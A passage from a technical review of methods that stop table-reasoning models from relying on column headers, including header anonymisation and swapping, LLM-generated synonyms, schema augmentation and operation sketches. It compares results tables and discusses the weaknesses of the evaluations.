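where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. Taken literally, this formula weakens a link without cutting it, because softmax turns a score of 0 into a positive weight. A complete block would need a score of minus infinity. Information can also take a detour. Tokens may attend to the operation directly above them, so "date" can influence `hop` in one layer and `hop` can influence `argmax` in the next. The mask makes the correct pairing easier to learn but does not rule out the wrong one.

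With both changes, T5's human-checked accuracy on the counterfactual samples rose from 41 to 71 out of 100, and GPT-2's from 31 to 43. BLEC*, the automatic measure that looks for the right operations, numbers and headers, shows how much each change contributed:

| Training | T5, standard | T5, counterfactual | GPT-2, standard | GPT-2, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 71.61 | 41.78 | 61.17 | 28.18 |
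| Mask only | 65.93 | 39.80 | 61.72 | 34.48 |
| Swapped headers only | 69.87 | 47.84 | 69.60 | 42.15 |
| Both | 83.42 | 59.58 | 71.70 | 48.83 |

For GPT-2, the gains from the two changes roughly add up on the counterfactual samples. The mask alone added 6.3 points, the swapped headers added 14.0, and both together added 20.7. For T5, the mask alone slightly lowered the score and the swapped headers added 6.1 points, but both together added 17.8. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues don't test, is that the mask disrupts what T5 learned in pretraining and the model needs the additional examples to adjust.

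The scores on the standard test set also rose, which is unusual for a method that removes a useful cue. Part of the rise occurred because the new training makes models more likely to copy headers into their sentences, which BLEC* rewards. A model without this training might leave out "nation" because "West Germany" already makes it obvious, and lose the point. On the standard set, T5's BLEC* score rose by almost 12 points, but human readers judged only one more sentence in 100 to be correct. On the counterfactual samples, they judged 30 more in 100 to be correct, so the improvement there is real.

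### Random strings or real headers

Liu and colleagues compared different kinds of replacement for T5, always with the mask in place:

| Replacement for the header | BLEC*, standard | BLEC*, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.93 | 39.80 |
| Random strings | 75.00 | 47.34 |
| Other real headers | 79.67 | 59.20 |
| Both in turn | 83.42 | 59.58 |

Real headers worked much better than random strings on the counterfactual samples, and mixing the two added almost nothing there. Liu and colleagues conclude that meaningful headers from the same kind of data make more effective training examples. TaNOS relies on arbitrary tokens, which seems to conflict with this conclusion, but the two methods are tested differently. The simplified model of fine-tuning suggests why they might need different replacement headers.

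Suppose a model has learned a large weight for "attendance" as a sign of "highest". If a random string replaces "attendance" in a training example, that weight doesn't change, because the word is absent. The model is trained to work without the word but gets no evidence against the association. If "attendance" itself replaces other headers, it appears with many different operations, and the resulting errors reduce its weight. Unlearning the old associations helps with the counterfactual samples, which contain familiar headers in unusual combinations. In most of the tests by Cho and colleagues, the familiar header is absent, and the model has to handle a name it has not seen in a table before.

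The tasks also have different outputs. A Logic2Text model has to write the header into a sentence, and training on random strings gives it little practice at doing this naturally. A FinQA program usually contains only operations and numbers, so an awkward header rarely has to appear in it. The arbitrary replacements in TaNOS are also less strange than random strings. Its published example changes "revenue" to "burger", a common word that a language model will have seen in pretraining.

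In finance, swapping one real header for another could teach the model a false definition, a risk that Logic2Text mostly avoids. If "revenue" replaced "return on equity" in a question, the program would still divide net income by equity, and the model would be taught that formula as the definition of revenue. An arbitrary word leaves the formula unexplained but doesn't attach it to another financial term. Cho and colleagues don't report testing other financial headers as replacements. A sensible test would swap headers only in questions that state the operation, such as "What was the percentage change in revenue?"

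Anonymising headers is undesirable in some applications. *Beyond Row-Level Prediction* (2026), a study of how well models represent whole tables, keeps column names in its main benchmark because they often carry a column's meaning and are normally available when someone searches for a table. The effect of replacing them with positional names depended on what a method reads. On one measure, a method that uses only column names and data types lost 0.29, while a similar one that also reads every value gained 0.01.

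### Renaming with realistic names

Synonyms and abbreviations keep a header's meaning, so training on them should help a model connect "revenue" with "turnover". Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate such examples, in a method called LETA. For each type of renaming, they showed it ten examples by human annotators, each with a table's headers and first two rows, and asked it to rename the columns of other tables in the same way. They did this three times to get varied names and added the results to the original training data.

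The method improved both of the models they trained:

| Model and training | Original questions | Synonyms | Abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.3 | 38.5 | 35.1 |
| TAPAS, rule-based changes | 45.3 | 40.8 | 38.9 |
| TAPAS, LETA | 46.5 | 42.4 | 40.7 |
| TAPEX | 57.3 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| TAPEX, rule-based changes | 53.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| TAPEX, LETA | 55.3 | 52.5 | 50.0 |

LETA raised accuracy on renamed headers by 3.9 to 5.7 points, recovering more than 60% of the accuracy lost to renaming in each case. The rule-based changes raised it less and lowered accuracy on the original questions more. Zhao and colleagues think that the language model's examples add less noise because they are more natural. Human judges scored 90% of the model's synonyms at least 4 out of 5, compared with 95.5% of the human annotators' synonyms. The model's synonyms cost about $1.50 per 100, and the annotators'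 cost $60.

The training data also contained altered cells and reworded questions, so the new headers may not account for the whole gain. The ten examples that GPT-3 imitated came from the same annotation project as the test data, which may have made the training headers unusually similar to the test headers.

In *EVOSCHEMA*, Zhang and colleagues pair each training question with several versions of its database. Some versions have renamed columns, and others have extra tables or tables split in two. The correct query is adjusted where necessary. Training on one question with many schemas is meant to make the model read the schema it is given. For added tables, the share of correct results rose from 37–40% to 52–58%.

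Training on changed headers did not help with renamed columns. Code Llama fell from 54% to 52%, Mistral from 55% to 54%, Llama 3 from 49% to 47% and SQLCoder from 56% to 55%. The score for choosing the right columns fell by 1.2 points for Llama 3 and changed by about half a point for the other three models.

There was less to gain here than in LETA's tests, because renaming had lowered these models' scores by only 2 to 6 points. A model with seven or eight billion parameters can already recognize that "sex" and "gender" can name the same column, whereas TAPAS and TAPEX have fewer than a billion parameters and had learned less beforehand. The mixture of training examples may also have reduced any benefit. Code Llama's column score on renamed columns was 77.53 when Zhang and colleagues trained it on altered columns without altered tables, 76.49 with the full mixture, and 76.50 with no altered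 data.

In one setting, where the training and test questions came from the same databases, training on altered schemas raised Code Llama's column score on renamed columns from 77.45 to 79.09. The score on the original names rose almost as much, from 79.54 to 80.89, so most of the gain had little to do with renaming.

### Encoders that recognise equivalent headers

Another way to handle synonymous headers is to give them similar representations in the model. An encoder turns each header into a list of numbers, and if "actor" and "actor names" get similar lists, a later component can treat them alike. *Segment-driven Structural Induction and Semantic Alignment for Heterogeneous Tabular Representation* (Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes NAVI, an encoder that does this for tables from one domain, such as films.

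NAVI reads a row as a series of segments, each made of a header and its value, such as "genre: drama". Position numbering restarts in each segment, so column order hardly matters. During training, the model has to recover hidden headers from their values and hidden values from their headers, so it learns a column's name partly from its contents.

A further training objective depends on how varied a column's values are, measured by their entropy:

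H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of rows with the value v. A column with the same value in every row has an entropy of 0, while one with four equally common values has an entropy of log 4. For the least varied columns, such as genre, training pulls the segments towards a shared representation of the header. For the most varied, such as title, it keeps the rows distinct.

Jung and Yoon tested NAVI by hiding a header and changing some of the others. Replacing headers with synonyms lowered its accuracy at recovering the hidden header from 99.95% to 97.60% on product tables and from 99.98% to 98.70% on film tables. BERT started lower, at 94.00% and 92.33%, but lost a similar amount, roughly 2 points on each. NAVI's clearest advantage was with shuffled columns, which barely affected its accuracy but lowered BERT's by 6 to 7 points. NAVI was also better at grouping headers that mean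 the same thing. On film tables, its F1 score for this was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for BERT.

*TRL-Bench* (2026) compares a column's representation before and after a change, and finds that another encoder, Starmie, is also nearly unaffected when a header is replaced with a synonym or abbreviation. Rewriting a column's contents in an equivalent form disrupted the encoders tested more than renaming did, though that result comes from only 29 tables.

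Neither study tests arithmetic, and a stable representation would not necessarily weaken a link between headers and operations. It could even extend a link learned for "revenue" to "turnover". These encoders might help models match a question to the right column, but that is a separate problem.

### The cost on unchanged tables

A header that usually goes with one operation is a useful clue on ordinary data, so a model that stops using it could do worse there. The methods differ a good deal in how much they lose. The table gives changes in percentage points, and for the pretraining in TaNOS the comparison is with the same pretraining on original headers:

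| Method | Changed headers | Unchanged headers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymised pretraining, four fields (Cho and colleagues) | +2.3 to +7.4 | +1.3 to +3.2 |
| Anonymised training, NumReason-500 (Cho and colleagues) | +16.0 | −0.1 |
| Swapped headers and mask, T5, human check (Liu and colleagues) | +30 | +1 |
| LETA (Zhao and colleagues) | +3.9 to +5.7 | −1.8 to −2.0 |
| Altered schemas (Zhang and colleagues) | −1 to −2 | 0 to −4 |

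The gains can't be compared between rows because the tasks and the changes to headers differ, but the losses are easier to interpret. Anonymisation caused almost no loss, possibly because the headers in NumReason-500 were already poor clues to the operation, and because in the four fields the models were later fine-tuned on ordinary headers. The loss could be larger if researchers anonymised FinQA's own training questions, where names like "return on equity" carry financial knowledge.

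Swapping headers made T5's sentences less like the human-written ones, which the human check for correctness doesn't measure. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, fell from 30.41 to 27.19 on the standard set. GPT-2 produced "the attendance with the highest score is 5032", which has the logic right but is not how a person would put it. When half of the training examples had swapped headers, the loss in BLEU was negligible, but much of the benefit was lost too. The BLEC* score on the counterfactual samples was 46.97, compared with 59.58 when every example had a swapped header.

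For database queries, the errors added by training on altered schemas seem to come more from noise in the altered data than from the loss of a useful clue. Zhang and colleagues examined questions that a model got wrong only after this training, and found that some of its queries contained conditions that weren't in the question. For example, when asked how many transactions customers had paid in Czech koruna on a certain morning, the model wrote a query that counted only transactions numbered 1 to 1,000.

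## Giving the model the operation

Changing the headers makes them less useful for predicting the operation. The other main part of TaNOS gives the model the operation, so the model doesn't have to predict it. Cho and colleagues add an operation sketch to the input, after the question and the table. A sketch is a short formula made of operations and row names, such as (revenue − revenue) / revenue for a percentage change. The model turns this sketch into a complete program.

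### What a sketch leaves open

Some sketches define the ratio a question asks for, so a model that has never learned the ratio can still answer. When a question in NumReason-500 asks for a company's return on equity, for example, the sketch is Net Income / Total Stockholders Equity. The program is `divide(97600000, 1167700000)`, which gives about 0.084.

Other sketches repeat information in the question. For example, the question about the percentage change in operating cash flow from the first quarter to the second comes with the sketch (Operating Cash Flow − Operating Cash Flow) / Operating Cash Flow.

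Neither kind specifies which cells to use. Suppose a table lists revenue of 80, 100 and 120 for 2018, 2019 and 2020. The sketch (revenue − revenue) / revenue has three slots with three candidates each, so there are 27 possible programs. For the change from 2019 to 2020, only (120 − 100) / 100 is correct. The model has to take the years from the question, match them to columns and put the numbers in the right order. It may also have to add a step, since the sketch of the cash flow program omits the final multiplication by 100.

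A sketch also names the rows. When Cho and colleagues anonymised headers in their 2024 study, they changed the description (their earlier term for a sketch) to match. If "revenue" becomes "lantern", the sketch becomes (lantern − lantern) / lantern, and the model can find the row by matching the word. A sketch therefore removes the choice of operation and makes the row easier to find.

Giving the model the operation also changes what fine-tuning rewards. In the invented training data, a model that predicted the operation from the header had a loss of 0.325 nats per question. A model that copies the operation from a sketch has a loss close to zero, so linking "revenue" to percentage change would barely lower its loss further. Learning how the wording of the question determines the operation would also barely lower it.

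### Writing the program before the question

TaNOS gets most of its examples with sketches from NumReason-500, whose questions all start as programs. For the small revenue table, the steps would be:

1. Software picks an operation, such as `add`.
2. It picks cells from the table, such as 100 and 120.
3. It runs `add(100, 120)` and stores the answer, 220.
4. It fills in a template: "What is the sum of revenue in 2019 and revenue in 2020?"
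5. GPT-3.5 rewords this as "What was total revenue over the two years?"

The sketch, revenue + revenue, describes the same program. The template only puts the program into words, so the program is always correct for the question. People who start from a question have to work out the program, and they sometimes get it wrong. One FinQA annotator, for example, divided by 1.6 twice to get a growth rate.

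The guarantee holds only if the last step preserves the meaning. If GPT-3.5 turned "the change from 2019 to 2020" into "the difference between 2019 and 2020", the sign of the answer would be ambiguous. Mistakes can also enter at other steps. *FinLLMs* (2024), which also generates financial questions from formulas, reports that 97.48% of 357 checked examples were correct. Errors arose when a language model missed units such as "millions" while extracting numbers from text.

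A program can also correctly answer a question that nobody would ask. One published example from NumReason-500 adds a company's common stock in one quarter to its common stock in the next, 46.9 million plus 46.9 million. Since common stock is a balance and not a flow, the sum counts the same amount twice.

Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, measured how much this kind of mismatch matters for database questions. They inspected 100 generated questions about geography and judged that users were unlikely to ask 31 of them. To isolate the effect of wording, they generated template questions from the programs behind real users' questions and had graduate students reword them. Models trained on the reworded questions scored about 9 points lower than models trained on the users' own words. *On The Ingredients of an Effective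 Zero-shot Semantic Parser* (2021) describes the same two gaps, in programs and in language, when software does the rewording.

This is one reason TaNOS continues with fine-tuning on questions written by people. The same order of work also suits test sets, where exact answers matter more than natural questions. *V-FiLLM* (2026) uses it to build a financial benchmark with a controlled number of reasoning steps.

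### Results with changed headers

Cho and colleagues tested sketches on the four versions of FinQA with headers from other fields, again fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10% of the questions. The table gives program accuracy in percent. "Full TaNOS" adds pretraining on anonymised headers to fine-tuning with sketches.

| Headers in fine-tuning | Test | Sketches at test time only | Sketches in fine-tuning and test | Full TaNOS |
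|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | in-domain | 48.08 | 66.79 | 68.85 |
| | cross-domain | 40.00 | 66.08 | 68.41 |
| Biology | in-domain | 51.79 | 66.67 | 66.79 |
| | cross-domain | 41.57 | 64.85 | 67.01 |
| Legal | in-domain | 48.46 | 67.05 | 66.41 |
| | cross-domain | 41.86 | 66.40 | 67.08 |
| Scientific | in-domain | 44.36 | 67.18 | 69.23 |
| | cross-domain | 40.87 | 64.48 | 67.34 |

Fine-tuning with sketches raised the mechanical model's cross-domain accuracy from 40.00% to 66.08%, and the full method raised it to 68.41%. Without sketches, accuracy was 11.6 points lower on average when the field changed. This average gap was 7.1 points with sketches at test time only, 1.5 points with sketches in fine-tuning, and 0.4 points with the full method, where no gap exceeded 2 points. Sketches therefore closed most of the gap without anonymised pretraining.

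When a model that had never seen a sketch in training was given one at test time, its accuracy rose by an average of 12 points on cross-domain tables, where the headers were unfamiliar, and 8 points on in-domain tables. The larger cross-domain gain is consistent with unfamiliar headers making the operation harder to choose. But a sketch repeats the row name, so it could also have helped the model find the row.

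Results from the smaller RoBERTa model are clearer evidence that a sketch does not remove all header dependence. After fine-tuning with sketches on mechanical headers, the model scored 54.61% on mechanical headers and 40.22% on arbitrary tokens. The sketch supplied the operation in both tests, so most of the extra errors probably came from choosing the wrong cells. When anonymised pretraining was added, the scores were 67.32% and 66.20%. For this model, the two parts of TaNOS seem to address different problems.

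### Several tables, new layouts and reworded sketches

Two other tests used real tables with harder or less familiar layouts. These are the program accuracies, in percent, after fine-tuning on 10% or all of the data:

| Training | MultiHiertt, 10% | MultiHiertt, all | Expert biology questions, 10% | Expert biology questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.43 | 61.96 | 57.38 | 62.30 |
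| With sketches | 68.28 | 82.65 | 62.18 | 68.85 |
| Full TaNOS | 70.63 | 82.90 | 63.85 | 70.26 |

On MultiHiertt, the full method gained 21 points over ordinary fine-tuning when both used all the data, and nearly all of the gain came from the sketches. MultiHiertt's programs are long, so a sketch specifies more steps there. For the question about the rise in Aerospace Systems' sales, a sketch might be (product − product) + (service − service). The model would still have to pick the right segment and years.

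The models tested on the biology questions had trained only on financial data. The full method's gain of 8 points is about ten of the 122 questions. (The published 70.26% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions, so the figure may be slightly off.) The same method scored 83.46% on FinQA, 13 points higher than on the biology questions. When only the headers differed, a change of field had lowered its score by less than 2 points. New layouts and new styles of question still caused many errors when the model received the operation.

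Cho and colleagues also had GPT-5 reword the sketches for FinQA. Program accuracy fell in every case:

| Training | Original sketches | Reworded sketches | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches only, 10% of the data | 74.49 | 69.62 | 4.87 |
| Sketches and pretraining on original headers, 10% | 75.38 | 71.67 | 3.71 |
| Full TaNOS, 10% | 77.44 | 72.95 | 4.49 |
| Full TaNOS, all the data | 83.46 | 75.90 | 7.56 |

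The model with the most fine-tuning lost the most when the sketches were reworded, which suggests that it had come to depend on their exact form. Cho and colleagues credit anonymisation with making models more robust to rewording. The full method had the highest score on reworded sketches at 10% of the data, but its score fell slightly more than that of the version without anonymisation.

### Removing the sketch

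Cho and colleagues present TaNOS as a way to teach structural reasoning in place of links between headers and operations. A model that had learned to work out the operation from the question and the table should manage reasonably well without a sketch. The fully trained LLaMA model does not, as its execution accuracy on FinQA shows:

| Training on all the data | With sketches at test time | Without sketches |
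|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.97 | 72.18 |
| Full TaNOS | 85.38 | 41.03 |

Without sketches, the TaNOS model scored 31 points lower than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. More TaNOS training data did not help a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, whose program accuracy without sketches was 28.85% with 10% of the data and 28.08% with all of it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same two amounts gave 47.69% and 62.05%. The extra examples apparently did not improve the TaNOS model's ability to choose an operation without a sketch.

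The model always had a sketch that contained the right operations, so it could lower the training loss without learning another way to find them. TaNOS removes the step at which a header could trigger the wrong operation and leaves the model to select cells. The model now depends on the sketch instead of the header for its operations.

Some of the drop may have a simpler cause, since every example in the model's fine-tuning data included a sketch. Leaving the sketch out of half the training examples would show whether one model can learn both to follow a sketch and to work without one.

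Some evidence suggests that TaNOS also improves cell selection. When models were fine-tuned on 10% of the FinQA data, with sketches provided in both fine-tuning and testing, anonymised pretraining raised program accuracy from 74.49% to 77.44%. Both models received the operations, so the gain probably came from better choices of cells. It is far smaller than the gain from the sketches.

Information about the correct calculation can also help in training without being needed later. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, showed the reference calculation only to a large "teacher" model, which wrote Python programs for the questions in TAT-QA. They kept the programs that ran and gave the right answer, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write them from the question, table and text alone. The smaller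 model then attempted the questions the teacher had failed, and they added its successful programs to the training data.

The smaller model answered 87.00% of test questions correctly without hints. The teacher, which had no fine-tuning, scored 78.46% with hints and 69.55% without. But the smaller model still has to choose operations itself, so it could learn to rely on headers. Dong and colleagues did not test it with changed headers.

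### Who writes the sketch

In the FinQA experiments, a rule-based program derived the sketches from the dataset, and Cho and colleagues used only questions for which this worked. The model therefore received the reference answer's operations, with row names that matched the table. A user's sketch might name the row differently or use the wrong formula.

Cho and colleagues reply that people who ask numerical questions usually know whether they want a sum, an average or a difference, so writing a sketch takes little effort. That is reasonable for an analyst who has the table open and wants the percentage change in revenue, but such an analyst's question normally names the operation already, and a model that interpreted it correctly would not need the sketch.

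The sketch is most useful when the question doesn't spell out the calculation, but then the user may not know it either. Someone who asks for a company's return on equity may not know which two numbers to divide. Someone who asked for the "net change" in tax positions would probably sketch a subtraction, although the reference program adds three amounts. When people without financial training tried FinQA, only 48.17% of their programs were correct, compared with 87.49% for experts. Cho and colleagues suggested in 2024 that their method could raise non-experts' accuracy to 79.61%, but that score came from automatically derived descriptions, whereas a person who picks the wrong operation would put it in the sketch.

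For standard ratios, software could look up the formula. *FinanceReasoning* tested this with a library of 3,133 financial functions, mostly written by GPT-4o from encyclopedia articles and revised by experts. Access to these functions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.2% to 91.6%. Such a library helps with defined ratios like return on equity, but not with working out whether a user wants the total or the percentage change in revenue.

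Cho and colleagues also propose using a small additional model to write the sketches. This would move the original problem to that model. If researchers fine-tuned it on the same financial questions, it could learn to write (revenue − revenue) / revenue whenever "revenue" appeared, and the main model would probably follow the wrong sketch.

### The comparison with GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

Cho and colleagues report that their small models outperform much larger ones on the table-only questions from FinQA. These are the execution accuracies, in percent:

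| Model | With sketches | Without sketches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.82 | 71.28 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.79 | 73.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.41 | 70.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 23.59 | 21.15 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.97 | 72.18 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, full TaNOS | 85.38 | 41.03 |

TaNOS reached 80.13% with sketches and only 10% of the data. Qwen-2.5-7B with the full method had the best result, 85.51%. Without sketches, the ordinary fine-tuned model was about level with the large models, and TaNOS was far behind them.

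The models also had different tasks. The fine-tuned models wrote programs, and software did the arithmetic. The others, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, had to return only the exact number. They had no training examples to show them FinQA's conventions for signs and percentages. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes automatically improved prompts for FinQA that spell out such details, including which formula to use and which number to subtract from which.

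The way a model answers can greatly affect its accuracy. Khatuya and colleagues list FinQA scores for Codex, an early code-writing model, of 25.60% when it answered directly and 40.40% when it wrote out its reasoning. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), having models write programs for software to run improved results by about a further 12% on average across eight datasets. Reasoning also seems to help newer models. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten model configurations on financial spreadsheets, and GPT-5.2 came second with reasoning, at 80.4%, but was outside the top four without it. GPT-5 can reason before it returns a number, so the instruction may have hurt it less than it hurt LLaMA.

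The scores of the LLaMA model without fine-tuning show how misleading a number-only score can be. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) let the same model reason step by step and measured 60.1% on FinQA's training questions, compared with 21.15% in the table. Wang used different questions and scored more generously, accepting answers within 2% of the reference and allowing for differences of scale, such as 20 instead of 0.2. Without the allowance for scale, the score would have been only about 24%. Cho and colleagues also make some allowance for percentages, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from scoring rather than reasoning.

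Errors in FinQA may also favour the TaNOS models. *FinanceReasoning* reports that 14.21% of the questions in a test set derived from FinQA needed a corrected answer or clearer wording. If a reference program uses the wrong formula, a sketch derived from it probably will too. A model trained to follow sketches would then score higher on that question than a model that calculates the right answer.
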